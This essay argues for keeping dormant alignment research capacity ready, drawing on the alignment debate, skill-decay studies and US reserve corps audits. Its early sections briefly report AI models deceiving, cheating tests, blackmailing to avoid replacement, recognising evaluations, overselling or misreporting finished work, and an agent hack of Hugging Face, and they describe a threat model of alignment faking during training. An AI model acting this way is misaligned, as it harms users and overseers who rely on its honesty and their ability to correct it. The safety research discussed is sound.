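# Keeping dormant alignment research capacity ready to scale

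## What dormant research capacity consists of and why it might be needed

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking whether they do. Dormant research capacity consists of researchers who could resume a line of research that few people now pursue, and the tools, records, permissions and organisations they would need. This capacity might be needed in a scenario that has not happened. In it, evidence accumulates that ordinary training, the methods companies already use to turn a text predictor into an assistant, is enough to align AI systems, so funders move their money and researchers take other jobs. Some years later, new evidence shows that the earlier systems were the easy cases, and developers want to revive the field quickly.

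How much harm the dispersal would do depends on how long rebuilding takes. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of the field, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that organisations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". Evidence about models can change faster than that. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recalls that deceptive and test-cheating models made him nervous enough in 2025 to write an internal memo. Within months the company's newer models scored far better on its audits, and he writes that the memo "didn't age well". The evidence could worsen just as quickly as it improved.

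### The argument for leaving and the argument for staying

Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues for the optimistic view in *Alignment will happen by default*. He is "fairly convinced", though not fully, that "intent-alignment is basically happening". He argues that as developers apply more reinforcement learning (training by reward), models get better at doing what developers want. He cites a test by the evaluation group Apollo in which a model acting as a stock trader buys on an inside tip. Instructions that strongly discouraged this behaviour reduced it almost to zero, so he thinks the model in the original test was guessing at its boss's wishes, as a subordinate would. He also cites an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave cut a model's lies from 25% to 5% by using a lie detector trained on its internal activity to set its rewards. He argues that each aligned model can help to supervise the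 next, and that "the tools we have now will probably suffice".

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

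Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, starts from much the same observations in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but worries that nobody has encountered the hard part of the problem yet. People can still read and judge what a model did, which gives them a ground truth to correct against. They lose that once a system's work is too complex for them to follow.

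The route to failure that most concerns Hubinger is training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Those tasks reward gathering resources and influence. Enough training on them probably produces a coherent agent with long-term goals, and most such agents would have reason to act aligned during training to keep those goals. Rewarding good outcomes would then no longer correct the goals, because the agent would already be producing good outcomes. In early 2024 he gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Almost two years later, he wrote that developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

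In the comments on Hubinger's essay, Garriga-Alonso concluded that Anthropic should carry on and "the rest of us should go do something else". He added that if everyone quit at once "we'd be in terrible shape". If researchers followed this advice, the companies would keep their teams, but the independent researchers who check on the companies would leave.

The two men disagree mainly about the next generation of models. Garriga-Alonso argues by induction that each new model is only slightly more capable than the one supervising it, so the method that worked last time will work again. Hubinger replied that capability grows exponentially, so the gap between supervisor and supervised keeps widening. Another participant, who had worked on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, objected that progress on that index is roughly linear, which suggests a constant gap. Hubinger pointed to other measures,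 including AI companies' revenue, but granted that revenue is hard to translate into the difficulty of oversight. Good behaviour by present models is therefore consistent with both positions, and a funder who withdrew because of it could be relying on evidence that has no bearing on the hard case.

Others question whether the present evidence is so good. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. How much alignment is enough also depends on the stakes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models are also better aligned, but holds that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

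A reversal could be sudden. Coefficient Giving notes that Greenblatt was available to help with an independent investigation when OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026. A reversal could also be slow and hard to date. Greenblatt, Westover and Khandelwal argue in an essay that developers who keep correcting models as they drift will remove the misalignment they can detect while the rest accumulates.

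The field is active and growing in late 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The latest headcount is older and less precise. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 600 full-time technical staff, twice its author's figure for 2022, and one commenter thought the true number might be 50–100% higher. Particular lines of work can still go dormant. The same count includes three groups that closed in 2024, one of them the technical arm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the mathematical theory of agents. The analysis now lists the institute as an advocacy group.

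### What alignment researchers do all day

Much of the work consists of building model organisms. The term comes from biology and here means a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can study it. Hubinger describes how he and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about an AI that panders to its own reward system. They then rewarded the model for some of the habits in the documents, and it took up the others without any reward.

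Researchers also run evaluations, such as the automated audits that Leike describes. In these audits, one model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to draw the model under test into misbehaving, while another model judges the transcript. He calls the method very imperfect but the best measure available. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, so researchers can check the scores by reading the model's internals (interpretability). With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found and removed a training dataset that caused much of this recognition. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned.

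Some researchers also test training methods. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid replacement, Anthropic's researchers made example conversations, training prompts and data for the reward system, and the measured rate of such behaviour fell to about zero. Others try to break what their colleagues have built. The Korean daily Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* (2026) describes an Anthropic job advert whose sample project is to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well existing defences hold.

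Leike writes that at the start of 2025, people on his side of Anthropic wrote most of their research code by hand. By January 2026, Claude wrote almost all of it, ran standard evaluations and fine-tuning mostly alone, and did most of the transcript reading. Research taste, his term for judging what is worth trying and which results to believe, took up only a small fraction of the researchers' time, but it was the part he was least sure could be automated. The work is changing so fast that even a skilled researcher who left in early 2025 would have returned a year later to a different job.

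### Five parts of capacity

The repair to Opus 4.5 shows what research capacity consists of. Such work needs practised people who can suspect that a good score is misleading and know where to look. It needs written knowledge of how others did similar work, in papers, protocols, code comments and records. It also needs working tools and models, including software that still runs. Researchers need permissions and access, because an outsider ordinarily cannot inspect the internals or training data of a commercial model. Finally, an organisation has to coordinate all this, if only so that findings reach the people who can retrain the model.

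The most important distinction is between practised skill and written knowledge. Practised skill is the ability to do the work now, shown by doing it. Having once learned the work, or having a good description of it on file, is not enough. Anthropic's researchers spent much of 2025 on supervising "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Leike says they do not really know why. A write-up could record what they tried and that it failed, but it would probably capture much less of their current sense of which variations are hopeless, and a newcomer would have to learn that again.

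Money buys some of the five parts faster than others. Resolution, a new alignment non-profit, went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, according to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026). But $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Resolution's list of ingredients begins with "a critical mass of world-class researchers" who work together as close teams. If assembling those teams is the slow part while the field is booming, it would presumably be slower after researchers had dispersed.

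### The mechanisms and a test for them

People in several fields have tried to keep such capacity through quiet periods, using mechanisms meant to preserve quite different things.

| Mechanism | What it is | Parts it claims to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve corps | A roster of people with other jobs who have agreed to answer a call-up | Practised people, sometimes permissions |
| Retainer | Regular payment for being available, separate from payment for work done | Practised people |
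| Standby capacity, or warm base | Staffed facilities or contracted services that a funder pays to stay ready at low output | People, tools, permissions and organisation |
| Hibernated study | A project that researchers design, pilot and get approved, then hold until an event triggers it | Written knowledge, permissions, some organisation |
| Maintained code | Software that someone keeps in working order as the systems around it change | Tools |
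| Archived models and documents | Stored models, data, papers and logs | Written knowledge and models |
| AI research agents | AI systems that carry out research tasks themselves | A substitute for practised people |
| Government institutes | Standing public bodies with their own technical staff | All five |

These claims are hard to check in advance, because a roster of names looks much like a reserve until somebody calls on it. To judge whether a mechanism keeps skills in practice, one can ask whether it makes people do the real work at intervals, on current systems, with feedback on the results.

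Reservists need to do real work, which means running the audit or training the model, not attending a briefing about it. They need to repeat it at intervals because one good performance is weak evidence of ability five years later, and to do it on current systems because the job changed so much during 2025 alone. They also need feedback, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. A reservist who audits a model and finds nothing has learned little unless somebody can tell her whether there was anything to find. Model organisms help because, as Hubinger points out, researchers construct the flaw so that they can check for it. A reservist who spent two weeks a year looking for a planted flaw in a recent model, and then heard whether she had found it, would meet all four requirements.

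A retainer by itself meets no part of the four-part test, because it pays only for availability. An archive also meets none, but it isn't meant to provide practice, and the written knowledge in it may still be worth its modest cost. For tools and permissions, it is enough to check that they still work when someone tries to use them. An exercise that passes the four-part test will usually check this too.

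The alignment field has not yet dispersed and re-formed, so most of the evidence has to come from medicine, defence and engineering, which have longer records of keeping capacity dormant. British researchers kept pandemic studies in hibernation for years before activating them for COVID-19, and the United States has spent three decades staying ready for a nuclear test it has not carried out. Cases like these show how people, paperwork and equipment hold up over years of waiting, which cannot be learned by reasoning about AI.

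The comparison has limits. A nurse who returns to a ward after five years treats much the same human bodies, but an alignment researcher would find models that did not exist when she left. A pandemic is also easy to recognize, while a reversal in the evidence on alignment could be disputed for a long time, and someone has to decide when to call researchers back. Alignment is also a small field, and losing thirty people out of several hundred could end a whole line of work, which is unlikely in a national medical reserve.

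Dispersed alignment researchers would probably stay close to the field. Many would take engineering jobs at AI companies and keep using current models every day, an advantage that retired weapons designers lack. But they would be expensive to keep on call. The Anthropic advert that Segye Ilbo describes offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a small retainer is unlikely to hold much of their attention.

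## Measurements of how fast people and organisations lose skill

A reserve of researchers is worth its cost only if its members can still do the work when called back. Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how quickly trained people lose their skills. In a typical experiment, they train a group on a task, test it at the end of training, and test it again after days or months without practice. Economists have looked for a similar effect in whole factories, where each unit can take more labour to make after production slows.

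### The rate of loss in individuals

Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, pooled 1,344 measurements from 457 reports of such experiments. They expressed the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread around the average. People lost about 0.08 standard deviations per month without regular use on tasks scored for accuracy, and 0.06 on tasks scored for speed or for a mix of the two. They had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

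These figures are consistent only if some skill is lost at the very start of the gap, before any monthly decline. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the article, fits a line to the accuracy data that starts at a loss of 0.25 standard deviations. A decline of 0.08 a month adds 0.52 over 6.5 months, for a total loss of 0.77. If that is half the gain from training, the full gain was about 1.54, close to Tatel's separate estimate of 1.49. Without the initial loss, the implied gain would be only 1.04. The same calculation works for speed (an initial loss of 0.14, an implied gain of 1.84 and a measured gain of 1.89) and for mixed scores (0.58, 2.48 and 2.47).

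Tatel also worked out how much of the original gain the lines leave at each point:

| Months without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 18 | none | 32% | 31% |
| 24 | none | 12% | 16% |

The accuracy column cannot be right at the bottom. At 24 months the line predicts a loss of 2.12 standard deviations, well over the 1.49 that people gained, which would leave them much worse at the task than before training. The predicted loss reaches the whole gain soon after 15 months, so real forgetting has to flatten out before then. The line also predicts a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation at zero months, before people have had any time to forget. The true curve probably falls steeply in the first days and more gently later, and a straight line averages over the two.

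Tatel tried curved lines too. They fitted no better than a straight line for speed or mixed scores. They fitted better for accuracy, but they implied that people regained skill at some point during the gap, which he thought made no sense, so he kept the straight line. The underlying problem is that there are few long experiments. Of the 493 gaps in his main dataset, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

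Studies of pilots supply some of the missing evidence about long gaps. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes a simulator test of carrier landings with 15 naval aviators. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than current aviators, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. In another study in the review, commercial pilots' performance on check rides kept falling until about five and a half years after they had qualified. The two studies differ on when the decline stops, and 15 aviators is a very small sample, but neither appears to show a total loss of skill within 15 months.

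The average rate can also be a poor guide to any particular skill. The length of the gap accounted for only about 14% of the real differences between studies in accuracy, and about 5% in speed. Some of the rest depends on the task. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell by 0.16 standard deviations a month on artificial laboratory tasks and by about 0.05 on real-world tasks. Including the initial drop, the loss over a year is roughly 2 standard deviations on laboratory tasks and 0.9 on real-world ones. Skill also declined less on tasks with many distinct steps than on simple ones, but Tatel could not separate the two effects because the real-world tasks were also the more complex ones.

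### Mental work and professional work

Nearly all of this evidence concerns manual tasks. Tatel included a study only if its test required some physical action, which ruled out reciting a procedure or taking a multiple-choice exam. The tasks he lists include resuscitation, intubation, assembling a firearm, golf putting, juggling and a few simple computer tasks. They don't include choosing which experiment to run next or suspecting that a good result is too good to be true.

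An older meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), also covered cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, and compared them with physical tasks, which require strength or coordination. Across all periods without practice, people lost 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. If research is a cognitive task, this suggests that Tatel and Ackerman's rates of skill loss are too low for it.

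There are reasons to doubt that reading. The cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with research. Half of the dataset's 178 data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. Arthur and colleagues also left out every study in which people rehearsed the task in their heads, because they counted that as practice. They expected cognitive skills to fade faster under this rule, since mental rehearsal helps cognitive tasks more than physical ones. A former alignment researcher who still reads papers and argues with old colleagues is doing something like mental rehearsal, so the 1.15 figure may overstate her loss.

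To test how much the choice of tasks matters, Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period but included only physical procedures. Within the first week, his accuracy tasks showed a loss of 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 1 in Arthur and colleagues' analysis. Beyond a year, the loss was larger in his data (2.51) than in theirs (1.27), but these figures rest on seven and three data points, so the reversal may be due to chance. The first-week difference rests on far more data and suggests that people lose memorised material faster than trained movements.

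Medicine comes closest to the skilled professional work that a research reserve would need. Tatel cites several studies of clinicians who had been away from a procedure:

- Surgical residents who returned from a spell in research felt that they had become worse at complex technical skills, and the faculty who supervised them agreed.
- Military physicians back from deployment lacked confidence in routine and acute procedures, especially those they had seldom met while away.
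- Two years after medical students had qualified in first aid and basic life support, only 5% could pass an assessment.

The first two studies recorded impressions and confidence, which are weaker evidence than measured performance. The third measured performance, but on a fixed drill that the students had probably spent little time learning. Tatel also warns that pass rates show little about how much skill people lost, because someone who narrowly fails counts the same as someone who has forgotten everything.

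The evidence on how fast research judgement fades is indirect and mixed. People appear to lose skill faster on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, but more slowly on complex real-world tasks than on simple artificial ones. Judgement in alignment research is both cognitive and complex, so I would not put a monthly rate on its decline.

These experiments also retest trainees on the same task, with the same golf ball or dummy patient. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 0.94 standard deviations when the second test took place in the same setting as the first, and 2.07 when the setting had changed. Only four data points came from changed settings, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Leike's account of 2025 suggests that alignment researchers would return to a changed job, and no retention experiment measures how much of what they remembered would be out of date.

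### Relearning, and how it hides the loss

People who have lost a skill usually recover it much faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the difference savings. The earliest experimenters noticed it in themselves. Tatel recounts how Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Hill practised typing daily for five months and tested how fast he could relearn it after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these early studies, performance was worse just after a break than just before it, but relearning took less time than the original learning.

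Gawron quotes a 1972 review in which Gardlin and Sitterley found that people typically got back to their final training level in fewer than half as many trials as they had originally needed. She also reports that lapsed commercial pilots regained proficiency with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. Lapsed private pilots, who presumably had less experience to draw on, needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

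Forgetting is hard to measure because people relearn quickly. Suppose someone who has not played golf for a year hits ten putts, and an experimenter reports her average miss. If the first putt misses by two feet and the other nine stop close to the hole, the average suggests that she has forgotten very little. But she was practising by the later putts, so only the first shows what she had retained. Tatel used the first attempt, or the first block of attempts, wherever a study reported it, but many studies gave only an overall score. He concludes that his estimates of decay may be too low.

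Some of his data look odd for this reason. In 378 of the 1,352 comparisons in the dissertation, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, so the second test may have continued the training. But 122 were longer than a week, and people do not normally get better at a skill without practising it.

Ackerman and Tatel (2024), in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, trained 150 people on four tasks and tested them again a month later to show how much the choice of measure matters. Two tasks simulated air traffic control, making this one of the few retention experiments on something like professional decision making. The other two were versions of a search task that tests perception and memory. Different ways of measuring and analysing the same performances led to different conclusions about how much skill people had lost, and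 relearning during the test was a particular source of bias.

A test of a research reserve that counted only mistakes could miss a serious loss of skill, because people can usually maintain accuracy by slowing down. Someone who suspects that she is rusty may work more carefully and make no more errors than before, but take far longer. Tatel found that where studies had measured both speed and accuracy, the losses in each were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.16.

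How much skill loss matters depends on how much warning there is. If evidence against current alignment methods built up over a year, returning researchers could spend the first month getting back into practice. Because relearning a skill is faster than learning it the first time, they could provide much of the capacity that a reserve would. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, investigators need good answers within days, so their first attempt matters most. Drills should record both the quality of the first attempt and the time taken to recover the old standard.

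### What slows the loss

The simplest protection against skill loss is to learn the skill more thoroughly initially. Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If someone needs ten attempts to complete a task without an error, five more would be 50% overlearning. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues, which both later meta-analyses cite, found that overlearning had a moderate effect on retention. Arthur and colleagues could hardly check this because 83% of their data points had no information about overlearning.

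The benefit of extra practice does not necessarily last. In one experiment that Gawron describes, people who had practised a tracking task for eight hours did no better two years later than people who had practised for one hour. But an alignment researcher with five years of daily work has overlearned much of the job to a degree that no experiment has tested, so her basic skills would probably last longer than these experiments suggest.

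Occasional practice during the gap also helps. Among Tatel's accuracy measures, the monthly loss was 0.06 standard deviations smaller when people had some opportunity to perform the task in between, such as an earlier retention test. The effect was similar for mixed scores, though not statistically reliable, and absent for speed. These results compare different studies, and the people who got practice may have differed in other ways. But an experiment in Gawron's review supports the finding. People tested at four weeks and again at six weeks did better on the second test than people first tested at six weeks.

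Macek, Vilter and Stubbs, also in Gawron's review, found that people lost less skill when their rehearsal was closer to the task, and that rehearsing every week for six weeks worked better than a warm-up after two weeks. The evidence is mixed on whether to rehearse the whole task or its parts. Whole-task rehearsal was best for tracking a moving target, while part-task rehearsal was best for a sequence of steps. For people whose original training had lasted ten days, rehearsal made no difference to the tracking task.

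Caines and Danoff compared military pilots who flew as part of their duties with pilots who did only "proficiency flying", meant to keep them current. According to Gawron, the second group had more deficiencies, in everything from take-off to navigation and tactics, and those who had been on proficiency flying for two years or more did worse than those who had not. The pilots were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so some of the difference may have other causes, but the result is what one would expect if a few hours in the air each month preserve less skill than a flying job does.

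Armed forces can also deliberately let a skill lapse and retrain people when they are needed. Wright, who surveyed US Army aviators in 1973, thought that excusing them from flying and giving them refresher training later would produce better-qualified aviators at lower cost than the traditional programme of regular flying. The evidence on savings gives this some support. But in tests of Army personnel in the 1970s, refresher training improved performance on some tasks and not on others.

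Exams and self-reports are not reliable ways to find out who needs a refresher. When Hollister and colleagues put private and commercial pilots through three test flights, total flight hours and time since certification predicted how well the pilots flew, but written quiz scores and the pilots' opinions of their own skill did not. For a research reserve, an annual questionnaire or even a written test would therefore be of little use in identifying who could still run an audit.

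### How organisations forget

An organisation can also lose ability when none of its members has forgotten anything, because the people who knew how to do things have left. Economists study the combined effect with a modified learning curve. The ordinary learning curve holds that the more units a plant has built, the fewer hours of labour each new one takes. To allow for forgetting, economists replace the number of units built with a stock of knowledge that shrinks over time:

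hₜ = a × Kₜ^(−b)

Kₜ = λ × Kₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here hₜ is the labour that one unit takes in month t, and a is a constant that sets the overall level. Kₜ is the stock of knowledge, counted in units of past production, and qₜ₋₁ is the number of units the plant finished in the previous month. The exponent b measures how strongly experience reduces labour. With b at 0.32, each doubling of the stock cuts the labour per unit by about 20%. Lambda (λ) is the share of the stock that remains from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing is lost and K is the total number of units ever built.

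Researchers estimate λ from how labour hours per unit change as output rises and falls. The estimate is close to 1 if those hours depend on everything the plant has ever made, and lower if they depend more on recent output.

Small differences in λ have a large effect over a year. The table shows two illustrative values of λ for a plant that has long run at a steady rate, with b at 0.32. For each value, it compares a year of no output with a year at one-tenth of normal output.

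| Monthly retention (λ) | Knowledge left after a 12-month stop | Extra labour per unit after the stop | Extra labour per unit after a year at one-tenth output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | about 200% | about 93% |
| 0.96 | 61% | about 17% | about 15% |

A small continuing programme roughly halves the extra labour if organisations forget quickly, but if they forget slowly, a year of low output preserves hardly more than a year of none. The case for paying a research group to keep working at a low level therefore depends heavily on which row is closer to the truth, and the best-known evidence has been disputed for decades.

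That evidence comes from Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers to a standard design during the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) used production data from several organisations and found that knowledge acquired through production "depreciates rapidly". Measuring a yard's experience by its total past output would therefore greatly overstate what it still knew. On this account, organisations belong nearer the first row of the table.

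The economist Peter Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built new data from primary sources in the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting than earlier researchers had reported, which moves the ships towards the second row. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) had already questioned how much they learned. Output per worker rose impressively at Calship, one of the largest yards, but he linked the rise to heavier investment in equipment and to a fall in quality, which he measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures.

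Thompson's objection also applies outside shipbuilding, because labour per unit is a poor measure of skill when equipment or quality is changing too. A plant can appear to have gained skill when it has only installed new cranes, or to have lost skill when it has started welding more carefully. Similarly, if an alignment research group produced fewer audits after a quiet year, its members might have lost skill, or they might have begun to check their results properly. I find Thompson's estimate for the ships the more believable of the two because he used better records, but neither should be applied to a research group.

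Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, provides a second test with a more complicated product, the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body Lockheed airliner whose production rate rose and fell with demand. The labour hours needed to build each aircraft went up again when production slowed, although the ordinary learning curve predicts that they should only go down. Benkard found that a model with forgetting explained the pattern, and that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next. This partial carry-over may matter as much as forgetting for alignment researchers, because the models they study change far more between generations than an airliner does between versions.

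Factory data of this kind cannot show why knowledge is lost, because when production slows, a company may lay people off while those who stay get less practice. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated these effects using records of ambulance companies and their individual staff. The records show how much of a company's past experience belonged to people who have since left, and how much belongs to people who stayed but have had less recent practice. Both turnover and skill decay contributed to forgetting, and turnover had about twice the effect.

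Ambulance work is very different from research, so the ratio could easily be different in other fields. Turnover would probably matter more in a field as small as alignment, where a replacement researcher is harder to find than a trained paramedic.

### The interval between sessions, and keeping people together

The hypothetical reservist in the previous section spends two weeks a year looking for planted flaws in a model. The retention experiments suggest that one session a year is too few. On Tatel's average line, people lose about a third of their gain in accuracy after three months and four-fifths after twelve. Real-world skills fade more slowly than the average, and experienced researchers start with far more practice than experimental subjects, so reservists would probably lose less. Even so, the same two weeks would do more good if split into several short sessions across the year.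 An interval of three to six months seems reasonable for the procedural parts of the work, such as setting up an evaluation or fine-tuning a model. There is no measured rate of loss for research judgement, so we can't derive an interval for it.

Regular practice can take more time than relearning. Suppose a skill takes 100 hours to learn. Relearning it would take fewer than 50 hours by Gardlin and Sitterley's estimate. Four half-day practice sessions a year take 16 hours, so after about three years practice has taken longer than relearning would. Regular practice is still worthwhile if a reversal might leave little time to prepare, because it allows a faster start.

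Relearning also requires a teacher and something to practise on. The lapsed pilots regained their skill in a few hours because they had instructors, working aircraft and an agreed standard to meet. A dispersed research field might have none of these. If everyone who could design a good audit had left, the first people back would have to work out the current methods themselves, and the savings that individuals show in experiments would shrink. A small group that kept doing the work and could train others would remove much of this problem. It would be valuable as a source of teachers whether λ turns out to be high or low.

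The ambulance study suggests that a funder should give priority to retaining people, and then to keeping their skills fresh. A researcher who has had no practice for a year can relearn much of what she knew, but if she leaves the roster, the funder loses access to that knowledge. This favours long commitments to a few people over a large roster with high turnover. It probably also favours calling up colleagues together, though none of these studies tested whether people who return as a team recover faster than people who return alone.

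## Audits and call-ups of reserve corps

The United States has kept reserve corps of clinicians, business executives and former soldiers for decades. Auditors and army psychologists have checked several of them, some during a real call-up.

### How a reserve corps works

The American military reserves are the best-documented example. Much of the detail comes from *Military Personnel* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, on the call-up after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

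Many reservists have already served on active duty. A typical recruit owes eight years of service and might spend four on active duty and four in reserve. In 2002 the Ready Reserve, the pool the President could draw from, had about 1.2 million members. Of these, 882,142 belonged to the Selected Reserve, whose members train regularly for pay. GAO's *Opportunities to Improve National Guard and Reserve Policies and Programs* (1988) puts their commitment at one weekend a month and about two weeks a year, or 38 days in all. Another 314,037 belonged to the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR), which consists mostly of trained people who left their units before their contracts ended. They have no scheduled training and receive no pay for belonging.

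In 2001 President Bush used a legal power to call up as many as a million reservists for up to two years. A narrower power covered 200,000 people for 270 days, and volunteers could serve without either limit. Neither compulsory power let the services call people up just to train them. Many of the Army's lower-priority units had to train before they could deploy, so the Army could not use them for urgent needs. A contract for research reservists should allow paid training before an emergency.

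A call-up also disrupts people's working lives. Half of the activated reservists interviewed for GAO's *Operation Desert Shield* (1991) had lost income. Federal law entitles reservists to return to their civilian jobs but does not require employers to make up the difference in pay.

Calling up reservists can be slow. After 2001, commanders stated what they needed, the Joint Staff checked and ranked the requests, the Secretary of Defense approved them, and the services then chose people and sent orders. This process normally took several weeks. Once reservists arrived, most finished their briefings and checks within four days, though some needed long training before they could deploy.

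Existing mobilisation plans also did not fit the emergency after 2001. In the 1991 Gulf War, fewer than ten deployment orders mobilised over 220,000 reservists. After 2001, the Secretary of Defense signed 246 orders for about 280,000, partly because commanders wanted individuals and small mixed teams. The main readiness database tracked only large units. Anyone reviving a line of alignment research would probably also want a few particular specialists, so a roster should record each person's skills.

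American reserves differ most in how their members practise between emergencies:

| Reserve | Members | Practice between emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Reserve Corps | Local volunteers, many of them clinicians | The day job, with some local training |
| National Disaster Medical System | Part-time federal employees, mostly clinicians | The day job, with team training |
| National Defense Executive Reserve | Business executives and other civilians | Management in the day job, but rarely the government role |
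| Selected Reserve | Members of military units | About 38 paid days a year |
| Individual Ready Reserve | Former soldiers with time left on their contracts | None, unless they volunteer |

### Clinicians who practise every day

The two civilian medical reserves recruit people who already treat patients. The Medical Reserve Corps, founded in 2002, is a network of local volunteer units, many of them attached to health departments. The National Disaster Medical System sends federal teams to disasters and pays their members when they deploy. The organisers check a nurse's licence, train her to work with the team and make sure they can reach her, but they don't have to teach her nursing.

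Relying on reservists' day jobs preserves their skills cheaply, but those jobs cover only part of what an emergency requires. In the Gulf War, the US Air Force mobilised medical reservists recruited through stipends and similar incentives. According to GulfLINK's *Reservist Qualifications* (1997), several of them "had little idea of how the military works" and had trouble with the uniform and the chain of command. Some were not qualified in the specialty the Air Force had on file for them.

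The Army's problems were more serious. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that the Army would have struggled to care for its wounded if the ground war had lasted much longer. Many medical reservists were unfit or untrained, and the records that officials used to assign doctors and nurses were incomplete and out of date.

Both civilian reserves responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams from the National Disaster Medical System cared for people evacuated from abroad and from cruise ships in early 2020, and Medical Reserve Corps volunteers later helped at testing and vaccination sites. Much of this work was routine, so it is better evidence of members' willingness to serve than of their skill.

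It is also hard to know how much capacity the reserves added, because many members were already working clinicians, and a nurse who joins a federal team leaves her own ward short-staffed. That matters little after a hurricane in another state, but a pandemic can fill hospitals everywhere at once.

### Executives who seldom trained

The National Defense Executive Reserve also relied on its members' day jobs, but most members had never done the work they would be called up to do. President Eisenhower established it in February 1956, under an order cited in the Federal Register (1994). According to guidance from FEMA (2007), which ran the programme, people from industry, labour unions, professional groups and universities would fill executive posts in the federal government during a national emergency.

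An executive's daily work gives her practice in management but not in running part of a government under emergency powers, which she could learn only through training. A 1964 executive order, reproduced by the Office of the Federal Register, limited reservists' activities to training for their emergency posts and barred them from advising on any matter pending before a department. The bar reduced conflicts of interest, but it also meant that reservists who received no training got no practice for those posts.

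GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983) found that most of the reserve's units held no regular training. Few agencies took part, membership was low and the programme had minimal funding. The central database of members was inaccurate and incomplete. In 1982, 26 years after the reserve was founded, FEMA updated the regulations, issued new identity cards and began work on a training plan.

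The reserve then seems to have faded away without a formal end. A records schedule at the National Archives, numbered 1987, lists about 2,300 members. FEMA was still issuing guidance for the reserve in 2007, and in 2013 the Department of Homeland Security proposed to update the rules for the reserve's personnel records. Neither the guidance nor the proposal shows that anyone was training, and no president appears to have activated the reserve.

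In 2025 Representative Nunn of Iowa proposed a bill, *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which suggests that no working reserve existed. According to a summary by the bill tracker CongressDocket, volunteers with specialised expertise would train and hold exercises before any activation, under conflict-of-interest rules settled in advance. The idea is still under discussion in Congress. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) discusses the executive reserve in its overview of that broader bill, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026.

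### Soldiers who drill and soldiers who don't

Regular training does not guarantee skill in the Selected Reserve. GAO reported in 1988 that about 277,000 of its members, nearly a quarter, lacked the individual skills their positions required. GAO's *Army Training* found that only about 60% of the reservists required to take a skill test took it, and that their pass rate was about 25% lower than that of active-duty soldiers. The auditors blamed scattered units, short training time, commanders who did not know how to design useful training, and unrealistic exercises. A research reserve that spent 38 days a year on the wrong activities would also fail the four-part test.

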